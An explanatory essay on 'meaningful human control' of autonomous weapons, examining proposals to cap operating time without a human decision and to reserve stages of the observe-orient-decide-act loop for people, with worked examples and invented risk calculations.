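# Time Limits and Decision-Stage Requirements for Human Control of Autonomous Weapons

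## Why "meaningful human control" needed more precise rules

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Militaries have used such weapons for years, mostly for narrow defensive jobs such as shooting down missiles headed for a ship. Most governments now say that people must keep control over these weapons, a demand usually called "meaningful human control", but states disagree about how much control it means and when a person must exercise it. To make the demand more precise, one proposal would limit how long a weapon may run without a new human decision, and another would require a human to carry out specified stages of the decision to attack.

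No definition of autonomous weapons is universally accepted. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) says the most cited one comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which defines them by function, as weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means applying force to it. A functional definition is useful partly because a government can otherwise avoid the issue by defining the term too narrowly. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that Britain's Ministry of Defence until recently used a definition so strict that some could claim under it to have no autonomous weapons and no plans for any.

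The functional test covers some fairly crude machines. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts mines, the close-in guns that protect ships, and certain loitering munitions (expendable armed drones that can wait over an area before attacking) as autonomous weapons. None of these needs artificial intelligence. A weapon does not qualify merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target that a person has already picked.

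What sets these weapons apart is how little the user knows at the moment of switching one on. Suppose a commander learns that enemy soldiers are moving along a certain road in utility trucks, the ordinary civilian kind. She launches a loitering munition and gives it a target profile, meaning the sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as marking a target: a certain shape, say, and a certain heat from the engine. She has now chosen a type of vehicle, a stretch of road and a starting time, but she has not chosen a truck. Whichever vehicle first matches the profile will trigger the strike, perhaps after four minutes and perhaps after fifty, at whatever point on the road it has reached. The ICRC uses utility trucks as its own example of a bad profile, because civilians fleeing the fighting may be driving trucks of the same shape. (An enemy submarine's sonar signature is a much better one,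 since a merchant ship is less likely to match it. Even there the user does not know which submarine the weapon will hit, or when.)

### What the law asks of the person who attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, puts duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules, and most of the argument about autonomous weapons depends on three of them.

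- The first is distinction: attackers must at all times tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. They may direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives.
- Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attackers expect civilian harm that would be excessive beside the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Nobody can fix the exchange rate between the two in numbers, so somebody has to judge.
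- Precautions in attack oblige attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate.

These duties fall on the commander, not the weapon, and with the truck-hunting munition she has to meet them all at launch. On the ICRC's reading, she must be satisfied then that every strike the munition could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for changes she can reasonably foresee. This is difficult on a road with traffic. A civilian truck that soldiers have requisitioned is a military objective only while they are using it, so a judgement that was right at launch may be wrong by the time of the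 strike.

### How the phrase arose and why it stayed vague

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law, thought the promise was weaker than it sounded. The group's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared it with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

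A Commons debate that June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), showed how both statements could stand. The government's speaker repeated the promise and conceded that some defensive systems could run in automatic mode, but said that a person always sets the parameters of that mode. If setting parameters is enough for control, our commander controlled the strike on the truck, whoever was driving it. Article 36 had already objected that such a promise rules out nothing, because nobody envisages an autonomous weapon that runs without a human setting some parameters for its mission.

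The group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and set conditions for it. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been identified as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack through a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 also argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each require timely thought about the target and its surroundings.

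Three years later Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, tried to fill the idea out for diplomats at the UN talks. (Moyes runs Article 36 and coined the phrase; Roff is a researcher on military ethics.) They began from two premises. People broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, with no real grasp of what is going on, is not in control either. From there they reached four elements:

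- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

These are sensible but very hard to fail. The third is the closest the list comes to a time limit, and Roff and Moyes allowed "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the setting. They also did not insist that a human intervene. If a weapon acts too fast for human reactions, another system or process could intervene instead. Their firmest requirement was that no weapon may move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. But they conceded that nobody has defined in practical terms what one attack is. An attack can involve several targets, and how far apart they may be and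 how long the attack may last are open questions. If a munition circles over the road for two days and hits six trucks, and that counts as one attack, a single launch order covers it. Roff and Moyes wanted the requirement of human control to stop armies from stretching the word "attack", but the requirement applies to each attack, so a broader definition would let a single order cover more.

As the phrase spread, people tended to drop even the words "over individual attacks". An early paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, pointed out that people could now mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions, or over the attack, and urged them to say which. The range of interpretations has not narrowed much since. *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland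 Michel, 2026) describes one camp that believes a human must keep a hand on the trigger, and another that believes an engineer exercises some of the control by writing targeting code long before the battle.

Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Roff and Moyes wrote that the particulars had been left open "so as to foster conversation and agreement", and about a decade after the phrase appeared Roff recalled, in CERL's *Magnifying human confusion*, that Moyes had privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to a negotiating table. It worked well for starting a conversation, because a government that wants a person to fire every shot and a government that is content with careful programming can both endorse it without changing anything they do. That openness becomes a problem when someone tries to write a rule. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that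 in 2025 the chair of the UN talks was still asking delegates whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can exercise their judgement beforehand.

Roff herself thinks the concept was misread more than it was empty. In her view, control always meant the processes and rules by which people manage force, not physical command of each shot, which no one has had over any weapon since the sling. That is a fair point against those who think control requires a hand on the trigger, but it leaves open which processes a commander must follow. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* takes a similarly broad view, in which designers, commanders and operators each supply some of the judgement, but still concludes that states must specify who exercises it, where and when.

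### Loops and stages

People who try to specify human control usually describe it in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if the weapon needs their approval for each attack. They are on the loop if they watch the weapon and can stop an attack it would otherwise carry out, and out of the loop if they neither approve nor supervise attacks once the weapon is active. Boulanin and colleagues classify a weapon with a human properly in the loop as remote-controlled rather than autonomous.

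Boulanin and colleagues adapt a scheme by Daniele Amoroso and colleagues to distinguish four arrangements. In the first, the user thinks about the target before every use of force. In the second, the system lists targets and the user chooses among them. In the third, the system selects a target and the user has to approve the strike. In the fourth, the system selects and strikes unless the user vetoes it. Boulanin and colleagues argue that if the user in the second or third arrangement only rubber-stamps what the machine has calculated, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon that passes for a remote-controlled one.

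The loop terms describe a person's power over the machine, but not which part of the thinking the person does. To describe that, many writers use a model from John Boyd, a US Air Force officer and strategist, who divided combat decisions into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. Critics find this OODA loop too neat, but it is useful for breaking an attack into stages. We can apply it to the truck example, this time with a crew flying the munition by remote control.

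The operators observe when the camera picks up a vehicle heading north. They orient when they work out that it is the right type of truck, that the men in the back seem to be carrying rifles, and that there is a clinic a little further up the road. They decide when they choose to attack the truck now, before it reaches the clinic. They act when they send the munition into its dive.

In the autonomous version, the same four stages take place after launch without human involvement. The sensors register a shape and a heat source, and the software compares these with the target profile. A match settles the decision, and the munition dives. The rifles and the clinic affect the decision only if someone programmed the software to account for them. The commander went through her own loop before launch, but she decided on a road and a category of vehicle. It therefore helps to reserve the term "target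 selection" for the choice of a particular object or person, rather than a category. Selection belongs to the "decide" stage and engagement to the "act" stage.

### Where the two refinements fit

In a 2020 joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and colleagues give the most practical account of what control can consist of. They sort the measures into three kinds.

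The first kind of measure limits the weapon itself. It restricts the types of target the weapon may attack, the area it may cover and for how long, and the effects of its warhead, and it can require the weapon to shut down or destroy itself if it goes outside those limits. The second kind controls the weapon's surroundings. A military can declare an exclusion zone at sea, or put up barriers and warning signs on land, to keep out civilians and civilian objects that could match the weapon's target profile. The third kind governs how people interact with the weapon during use. It covers supervision, the ability to intervene or deactivate the weapon, and the training people need to do these things effectively.

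Some experts at the project's 2019 workshop thought that sufficiently sophisticated weapons would one day need less control from their users, while others thought that IHL requires human judgement about each attack, however sophisticated the weapon. Both groups nevertheless accepted all three kinds of measure as a minimum.

A cap on operating time belongs to the first kind. It also makes up for weak control over the surroundings, because what a commander knows about the road is more likely to stay true for ten minutes than for ten hours. A requirement that a human perform a particular stage belongs to the third kind. If that stage comes after launch, the requirement depends on a working communications link. An enemy can jam the link, leaving only the limits already built into the weapon.

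Both refinements do cut against one of the study's findings. After working through scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, the authors concluded that no single combination of measures is likely to suit every situation, and they recommended choosing case by case. That is probably right as military advice. But a standard that changes with every case is hard to break, and it leaves an outsider with little to check. The two refinements give up some of that flexibility for a rule that someone can violate:

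- No more than *T* minutes without a human decision.
- A human must do stage *X*.

For illustration, let *T* be 20 minutes and *X* be target selection. If the munition hits a truck fifty minutes after launch and nobody has made a decision about the attack since launch, the commander has broken the first rule. If it hits a truck after four minutes, she has kept the first rule but broken the second, because the software selected the truck. This is true even if everyone in it was a soldier. An operator could also select a truck by hand, lose sight of it behind a hill, and leave the munition to find it again and strike half an hour later. That would keep the second rule but break the first, because the last human decision would be thirty minutes old.

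## How a limit on operating time works

The rule "no more than *T* minutes without a human decision" is too incomplete to program into a munition. It also needs to specify what starts the clock, what counts as a new decision, and what the munition should do when the time is up. These details can change what the rule permits more than a change in *T* would.

### Starting the clock

This invented example again uses the truck-hunting munition, now with a 20-minute cap. At 13:00 a reconnaissance drone photographs soldiers but no civilians on the road. The commander studies the pictures and launches the munition at 14:00. It flies 40 minutes to the road with its attack function off, and at 14:40 an operator sends the command to arm it. At 14:48 the operator sees an empty road on the live video and confirms that the hunt should go on. The radio link fails at 14:50, and at 15:05 the munition strikes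 a truck that matches its profile.

Whether the strike broke the cap depends entirely on when the clock started.

| What starts the clock | Time | Minutes elapsed at the strike | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pictures behind the launch decision | 13:00 | 125 | No |
| Launch | 14:00 | 65 | No |
| Activation | 14:40 | 25 | No |
| Last human decision | 14:48 | 17 | Yes |
| Loss of contact | 14:50 | 15 | Yes |

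Launch is the easiest of these events to record and the hardest to dispute later. But a time limit that starts at launch also counts the flight to the target area, when the munition cannot attack anybody, so a munition launched from farther away has less time left in which it can attack.

A clock that starts at activation matches the period of danger more closely. The ICRC says an attack starts at activation, which it defines as the point from which the system no longer needs a human to select and engage targets. This wording matters when nobody sends an arming command. Suppose an onboard timer had armed the munition at 14:40. It would have last needed a human at launch, so on the natural reading of the definition the clock would start at 14:00. Without that reading, an army could launch a weapon on Monday, have its software "activate" it on Thursday, and claim a new 20 minutes.

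Lawyers disagree about whether an attack starts at activation. Boulanin and colleagues describe a rival view that it starts when the weapon detects or selects a target. Under that view, a cap on the length of an attack would achieve almost nothing, because a munition could circle for two days before picking out and hitting a truck, and the attack would count as lasting only a few seconds. Boulanin and colleagues reject this view because everything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger as soon as the weapon is activated, whether or not the sensors have found it. The ICRC also rejects it, because the law requires humans to assess the attack, and with an autonomous weapon they can only do so before they activate it.

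For any weapon with a radio link, a time limit is most permissive when the clock starts at loss of contact. No limit applies while the link works, even if the operator is not watching the weapon. The rule is a decent fail-safe, but a working link does not mean that the operator has made a decision about the weapon's use.

The last option is to start the clock at the last human decision, as the proposed rule does. This option is also the easiest to abuse, because someone has to judge whether the operator's glance at 14:48 was a decision. The information behind a decision can also be much older than the decision itself. The ICRC expects attackers to use up-to-date information and to keep collecting and analysing it up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. The commander who launched at 14:00 used pictures from 13:00, which were already at least an hour old when any of these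 clocks started. A careful rule would therefore also limit the age of the information at launch.

### Renewing the time

If an operator can renew a weapon's time limit with a keystroke, the limit doesn't ensure that they review the situation. Under a 20-minute limit, an operator who presses "continue" every 19 minutes can keep a munition searching for targets until its fuel runs out, because each press counts as a decision. Some trains have a similar control, a pedal or button that the driver must press regularly to stop the brakes from coming on. Pressing it proves that the driver is awake, but not that they have looked at the signals.

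An operator who renews a weapon's operating time should make the launch judgement again. This would require a recent view of the area, some idea of what has changed, and a real option to stop. A single confirmation for thirty munitions would rarely meet that standard unless all thirty were in much the same place.

A time limit can constrain supervised weapons only if the supervisor must take a positive action to renew it. A supervisor who doesn't use the veto may still be watching closely and deciding, minute by minute, not to intervene. But if those decisions counted as renewals, the clock would stay at zero for every weapon with a human on the loop, and the limit would apply only to weapons that nobody watches.

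A strike also shouldn't restart the time limit, because the weapon would then gain time by attacking. The ICRC treats each occasion on which a weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as a separate attack, and counts the time for all of these attacks from activation. A munition that hits trucks 4, 11 and 19 minutes after activation has therefore carried out three attacks based on one human decision, which was 19 minutes old by the last strike. This partly settles what counts as one attack, a question Roff and Moyes left open. But nobody has to make a new decision between strikes unless the rule also says that a strike ends the permission to attack.

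A time limit also has to specify whether pauses count. Suppose a munition switches its attack function off for three hours and then on again. It could not have hit anything during those hours, so a limit on exposure to mistaken strikes should exclude the pause. But the commander's knowledge of the road is now three hours older, and civilians have had that time to arrive, so a limit on the age of information should include it. A single cap can serve both purposes only if it counts paused time, which is the cautious choice.

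### When the time runs out

The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) describes how a treaty might handle the end of a mission. If the user cannot intervene in time and switch a weapon off, the ICRC would require the weapon to carry a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with self-deactivation as a backup. The submission defines a self-destruction mechanism as one that destroys the weapon automatically, and self-deactivation as making the weapon inoperable by irreversibly using up a part it needs, such as a battery.

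The backup must ensure that the weapon no longer works as an autonomous weapon once it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched". This wording comes from a treaty on mines and sets the end point by purpose instead of by time. But a battery can't detect that a purpose has lapsed. If the munition is there to stop trucks from reaching a bridge, and the enemy takes the bridge by another route, nothing on board will detect the change. Someone therefore has to estimate before launch how long the purpose will last and set a time limit to match, by choosing a suitable battery or timer.

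How short a time limit an army will accept depends partly on what the munition does when the limit expires. Replacing munitions that destroy themselves is expensive, so an army that loses one every 20 minutes will press for longer limits. A munition that destroys itself could also explode or fall on a village. One that shuts down instead may leave a live warhead in a field. A cheaper option is for the munition to keep flying without attacking until an operator renews its permission or takes over the controls. The ICRC's wording seems to allow this, since such a munition has stopped working as an *autonomous* weapon. But this needs a radio link, and if the link is down, the munition must eventually destroy itself or shut down.

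If the operator has to renew the time limit over a communications link, an enemy can defend itself by jamming the link, which will leave the munition harmless within 20 minutes. Armies will dislike that, because they want autonomy partly so they can keep fighting when communications fail. A limit that starts at launch and can't be renewed removes the enemy's advantage, but it also prevents the army from extending a mission that is going well.

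A munition might start its dive at a truck ten seconds before the limit but need fifteen seconds to arrive. Breaking off the dive late could make it hit something else and do more harm than hitting the truck. If the limit applies until impact, the software has to block any dive that can't finish in time, so the munition can't start an attack in the last few seconds of the permitted period.

### Why the ICRC wants a limit on duration

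According to the ICRC, the legal duties require control over the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control of the weapon at every stage. Since the commander has to vouch at launch for every strike the munition might make, she can have that control only if there are few possible strikes.

The ICRC argues that changes on the ground become larger and more likely with a wider area, a longer operation and a more fluid situation, and that any of these changes can invalidate the judgement made at activation. A commander can more or less picture the handful of strikes possible in ten minutes over two kilometres of road. Over six hours and a whole province, so many strikes are possible that she is in effect approving attacks on trucks in general. Limits on duration, area and scale ensure that she is judging an attack she can describe.

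Proportionality also depends on time because military advantage can expire. The ICRC gives the example of loitering weapons launched against enemy radars as part of a larger air attack. In judging each strike, the attacker may count what destroying that radar contributes to the larger attack, but that larger attack must be a finite event with defined limits. Suppose the aircraft pass over at 3:00 a.m. Destroying a radar at 2:50 may save several crews, which could justify some risk to people living nearby. By 9:00, the aircraft have been home for hours, and the same strike, with the same risk to those people, brings much less military advantage.

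Boulanin and colleagues add an ethical argument for a time limit that doesn't depend on mistakes. An autonomous weapon puts distance between a person's decision to use force and the result, partly through a delay that can last hours, days, weeks or even months. As the delay grows, the link between what the person intended and what happened weakens, and the person may feel less responsible for it. Anyone convinced by this would want a time limit even on a weapon that never hit the wrong target. But the argument gives little help in choosing how long the limit should be, since nobody has shown that responsibility fades noticeably between the tenth minute and the fortieth.

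### Damage before anyone can step in

Safety engineering would support a similar limit even without legal arguments. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, assumes that a weapon works properly under most conditions and asks what happens when it doesn't. He defines the weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a human can correct it. This depends on how inherently dangerous the weapon is, how long the correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, and how far it can reach.

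How quickly a failure can be corrected depends on the human's role. A weapon that stops for approval after each attack gives its operator a chance to notice a problem before the next one. With a supervised weapon, correction is delayed while the signal travels and the person works out what is happening. With an unsupervised weapon, nobody can correct a failure until the mission ends, so it can last as long as the mission, and a time cap directly limits that length.

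Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same fault and mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars, the HARM could attack one only if it was in the missile's narrow field of view during its short flight. The Harpy would have over thirty times as long to find one and could search a much wider area.

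The short flight also changes what the person decides. Because a HARM can barely search, it is useful only if someone fires it at a known or likely radar, and that person can check whether the radar is next to a block of flats. A person who launches a Harpy, by contrast, is deciding about radars across a whole region. A short enough time limit, together with a narrow field of view, therefore forces the user to choose a specific target instead of a category, as well as reducing the number of accidents.

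The Harpy can hit only one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack. Scharre contrasts it with a hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and could keep attacking the wrong targets until it had fired them all. A time limit is weak protection against such a drone. If it carries six missiles and fires one every ten seconds, it runs out within a minute, long before a 20-minute limit would stop it.

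He also points out that identical weapons share the same faults, so a bug in one munition is probably in all of them. Thousands of human soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. If an army has two hundred munitions in the air, a 20-minute cap on each one still allows the same failure in all two hundred, for up to 20 minutes each.

A human check may not end a failure even if it happens on time. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre discusses, the operators were in the control room throughout. They took eight minutes to discover that one valve was shut and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another was stuck open, because a repair tag hid one indicator light and another light had failed. A cap on the time between human decisions guarantees a check, but the person checking may see nothing wrong on the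 screen and renew the mission.

### An illustration: how mistakes add up

A rough calculation shows how much a time limit achieves. All the numbers are invented. A munition flies over open country and looks for military trucks. Some civilian trucks look similar to its sensors, and now and then it mistakes one for a target. The expected number of wrong attacks is

*N* = density of look-alikes × error rate × area searched,

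where the area searched is the width of the strip that the sensor covers, times the speed, times the time.

A munition that flies at 150 km/h with a sensor covering a strip 1 km wide searches 75 square kilometres in half an hour and 900 in six hours. If there is one target look-alike per five square kilometres, the munition passes 15 in half an hour and 180 in six hours. If it mistakes 1% of them for targets, the expected number of mistakes, *N*, is 0.15 in half an hour and 1.8 in six hours.

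If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − exp(−*N*). This is 14% for the half-hour flight and 83% for the six-hour flight, where the 1% error rate applies to 180 trucks.

If the speed doubles to 300 km/h and the time halves to fifteen minutes, the munition still searches 75 square kilometres, and *N* is still 0.15. A state that agreed to halve its operating times could therefore leave the risk unchanged by buying faster munitions or fitting wider sensors. It could also stay within a half-hour cap by using twelve munitions that each fly for half an hour over different ground. Together they also search 900 square kilometres, which brings *N* back to 1.8.

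The calculation makes several assumptions, some of which can make the weapon look safer than it is. It assumes that the trucks are spread evenly over the landscape, but they gather on roads, which is where the munition will look. It treats errors as independent, each with a 1% chance, but the software might misidentify one make of civilian truck every time, and a convoy of that make would then lead to a string of wrong attacks. The calculation also assumes that the munition never searches the same ground twice, has enough ammunition for every mistake, and encounters no real targets that would use up ammunition.

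The last of these matters most for a single-use munition, which may hit a real target first and can attack only once, so it cannot make 1.8 wrong attacks. Suppose there is also one military truck per 100 square kilometres, and the munition recognises 80% of those it passes. At 150 km/h it would find real targets at a rate of 1.2 an hour and mistake civilian trucks for targets at a rate of 0.3 an hour, so the odds are four to one that any strike hits a military truck. In half an hour it has a 42% chance of hitting a military truck and an 11% chance of hitting a civilian one. Over six hours these chances rise to 80% and 20%.

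The longer flight roughly doubles both figures and leaves the odds at four to one. In this simple model, a time cap prevents wrong strikes only by reducing the total number of strikes, not by making them more accurate. If an army responds to the cap by launching a new munition every half hour, civilians will make up the same proportion of the dead, unless whoever approves the next launch learns something between launches and acts on it.

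The model also shows that long flights are most dangerous when the intelligence was wrong and there are no military trucks in the area. Even a single-use munition can then hit only look-alikes, and its chance of killing civilians returns to 14% after half an hour and 83% after six hours. The longer a munition searches without finding anything, the more reason there is to suspect that it is in the wrong place, but a weapon with long endurance keeps searching.

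### How quickly a judgement goes stale

So far the number of civilians has stayed constant, but on a real road it changes. Suppose civilians arrive on a stretch of road at random, once every two hours on average, and the commander has just confirmed that it is clear. The chance that none has arrived after a time *t* is exp(−*t* / 2 hours). After ten minutes this chance is 92%, so the road is probably still clear. After three hours it is 22%, and she would do better to assume that the road is no longer clear.

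The next table compares this with the earlier risk of a wrong attack, for a munition that has spare ammunition and encounters no real targets.

| Time since the human decision | Area searched (sq km) | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one | Chance that no civilians have come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 25 | 0.05 | 5% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 75 | 0.15 | 14% | 78% |
| 3 hours | 450 | 0.9 | 59% | 22% |
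| 6 hours | 900 | 1.8 | 83% | 5% |

The last two columns can't be multiplied together, because the column for wrong attacks assumes a fixed number of look-alikes across open country, while the last column covers a single place that was clear at the start. In practice, the two effects make each other worse. If an area starts with no civilian trucks and they arrive steadily and stay, their density rises along with the area searched. The expected number of mistakes then grows with the square of the time, so a flight twelve times as long would produce 144 times as many.

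The best argument for a time cap is that many short flights differ from one long one because the commander must decide again before each launch. If she has to decide every half hour, she can see that families have started to use the road and call off the hunt. With a single six-hour launch, she may not find out until afterwards. The cap can protect those families only if she checks the road before renewing the mission and is willing to stop.

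Assuming a steady average of one arrival every two hours is also generous, because refugees travel in groups and their numbers depend on the fighting. Shelling in the next village could cut the average gap between arrivals to ten minutes. If the commander's own side is about to shell that village, she can foresee that people will flee and must allow for it, but she can't predict every breakdown or rumour that sends people down a different road.

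### What a time limit needs beside it

High speed and a wide sensor can make a time limit ineffective by letting a munition search more ground in the same time, but they matter much less if the munition may not leave a defined area. A faster munition confined to 75 square kilometres soon runs out of new ground to search. It can still make mistakes after that, because new vehicles keep arriving and a parked truck that it correctly ignored from the south may look different from the north. An area limit therefore can't replace a time limit, but the two work better together than either does alone.

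The choice of target can matter more than either. If the munition targets tanks instead of trucks, and only one civilian vehicle per 500 square kilometres could be mistaken for a tank, *N* over the full six hours is 0.018, compared with 0.15 for half an hour of targeting trucks. On these numbers, changing the target reduces the risk by a factor of 100, while cutting the flight from six hours to half an hour reduces it by a factor of 12. This fits the ICRC's proposal that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The legal status of these objects is also less likely to change during the flight.

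A limit on the number of attacks is most useful for a fast-firing weapon with plenty of ammunition, which a time limit restrains least. If the weapon must stop after one strike, a fault can cause only one wrong strike, however quickly it fires. The limit must also cover the whole group of weapons, or an army can get round it by launching more of them. The ICRC asks for all of these restrictions together, along with keeping the weapons away from civilians and giving the user, as far as feasible, the ability to supervise them and switch them off.

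### Is any number arbitrary?

The ICRC asks states to limit how long autonomous weapons operate, but neither its 2024 treaty proposals nor its longer 2025 legal paper gives a figure in minutes or hours. Boulanin and colleagues explain that a figure is hard to give because the permissible duration depends on factors including the kind of weapon and where it is.

Critics can object that a twenty-minute cap is arbitrary, because nothing happens at the twentieth minute that makes a strike at nineteen minutes acceptable and one at twenty-one unacceptable. There is also no single limit that fits all the weapons already in service. A gun that defends a ship against missiles may need to stay in automatic mode for hours, but it doesn't roam, its targets hardly resemble anything civilian, and a sailor is watching it. Twenty minutes would be needlessly strict for that gun and far too lax for a weapon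 that hunts trucks on a busy street.

A military could instead set the cap separately for each mission, using a fixed standard such as keeping the chance that no civilians have arrived above 90%. If civilians come every two hours on average, this allows about 13 minutes. On a desert track where someone passes every two days, it allows about five hours. On a city street where someone passes every minute, it allows about six seconds, which in effect forbids the weapon there. These times all follow from one standard and an estimate of the traffic, so they aren't arbitrary in the way that a flat 20 minutes is.

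The reply partly works, but someone still had to choose the 90% figure. It also loses part of the appeal of a fixed time limit, which is that an outsider can tell whether a commander has broken it. If the commander sets the limit from her own estimate of the traffic, she can choose whatever length the mission requires, and it is difficult to prove that an optimistic estimate was dishonest.

As a compromise, states could agree on a maximum operating time for each class of weapon, such as roaming munitions that attack vehicles, and require commanders to set and record a shorter limit before each mission is launched. The maximum would be somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit, but that is tolerable in a rule meant to exclude the worst cases. Weapons law already contains such figures. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes,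 although exceeding that weight does not make a projectile humane. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, but only if each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic means of destroying and deactivating itself. The limit of ten was acceptable partly because weapons also had to meet these other conditions.

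Commanders may treat a time limit as an allowance. The ICRC guards against this by insisting that new limits would add to existing law without replacing any of it, and that a self-deactivation device does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. A commander who sends a truck-hunting munition over a crowded market with a two-minute timer is well within the limit but may still have launched an indiscriminate attack.

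## Requiring a human at particular stages of the decision cycle

A time limit controls how old the last human decision can be when the weapon strikes, but not what that decision was about. A commander could renew the hunt for trucks every ten minutes, studying the road carefully each time, without ever choosing a particular truck. A stage requirement addresses this by reserving a specific part of the attack for a person. Its effect depends on which part, because people contribute different things at each of the four stages of Boyd's loop.

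### What a person contributes at each stage

A weapon observes by collecting data such as camera images, heat readings and radar signals. People can't see heat or detect radar, so it wouldn't make sense to reserve all of this work for them. A sensible requirement would give a person their own view of the scene, such as live video, instead of a symbol that software has placed on a map. Without that view, people know only what the sensors measure and the designers decided to pass on. For example, a heat sensor picks up a warm engine but may miss the white sheet a family has tied to the vehicle's roof.

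The law can also regulate observation without requiring a human to do it. Marra and McNeil (2013), in *Understanding "the Loop"*, suggest that the law could require a machine on a lethal mission to observe for longer, or with more kinds of sensor, if its first scan indicates that proportionality will be hard to judge, for example because a figure's height or gait suggests a child.

At the orient stage, software turns the data into a claim about the world, such as "military truck, heading north". Requiring a human at this stage means that a person works out what the object is and what is happening around it. Software working alone can miss context, such as mattresses tied to a truck, that would make most people think of refugees. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) makes the much broader claim that AI cannot reliably support, let alone replace, human understanding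 of the strategic environment. Recognising a truck is far easier than judging an enemy government's intentions, so that claim doesn't settle whether a person or software should identify objects at this stage.

Marra and McNeil think deciding is perhaps the hardest stage for a machine. The software may attack anything that matches the target profile closely enough. Requiring a human at this stage would mean that a person chooses to attack this object now over the other options, including not attacking. That person can also make the proportionality judgement.

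Marra and McNeil also imagine a robot that normally acts only when it has at least a 90% chance of success, but accepts 80% when it gets stuck. A munition built this way might accept poorer target matches as its fuel ran out. People also lower their standards under pressure, but then at least somebody has chosen to take the risk.

Machines already carry out much of the act stage, since many missiles steer themselves after a pilot fires them. Requiring a human at this stage would therefore cover only the final command to release the weapon. Giving that command may take little thought, but it is the last chance to notice that something has changed. If software gives the command, the strike can come long after a person chose the target.

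### Writing different rules for different stages

Marra and McNeil, then law clerks in the US federal courts, proposed using the loop for regulation. They thought the argument over whether humans are "in" or "out" of the loop was too crude, because a drone goes through the loop dozens or thousands of times in a mission. Most of these loops end in a small movement. The law could let a drone complete those alone and impose stricter rules on any loop that ends in a shot.

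For the stricter rules they borrow a ten-level scale from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied automation. At Level 1 the computer gives no help, and at Level 10 it ignores the human completely. The levels that matter most here lie between them:

- At Level 3, the computer narrows the options down to a few.
- At Level 4, it suggests one option.
- At Level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
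- At Level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the action and then goes ahead.

Marra and McNeil suggest that regulations could bar any system from operating above Level 5 when firing, even if the technology would allow more. A Level 5 system fires only if its operator approves, whereas a Level 6 system fires unless its operator vetoes the shot, so a Level 6 drone would shoot even if the operator were distracted or the radio link failed.

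Level 5 still lets the software find the truck, classify it and select it as the target, while the operator only approves or rejects that choice. A rule that a human must select the target would have to cap automation at about Level 3, where the operator chooses from a list.

They also recognise that the right rule depends on its purpose. A state that cares most about accuracy might demand long observation and a high confidence level before the machine may act. A state that cares most about accountability might demand human sign-off for every shot, or it might let the machine decide to kill, provided that a human is responsible for its errors. That last option involves no human at any stage after launch, so a rule can hold someone accountable for an attack without requiring them to take part in it.

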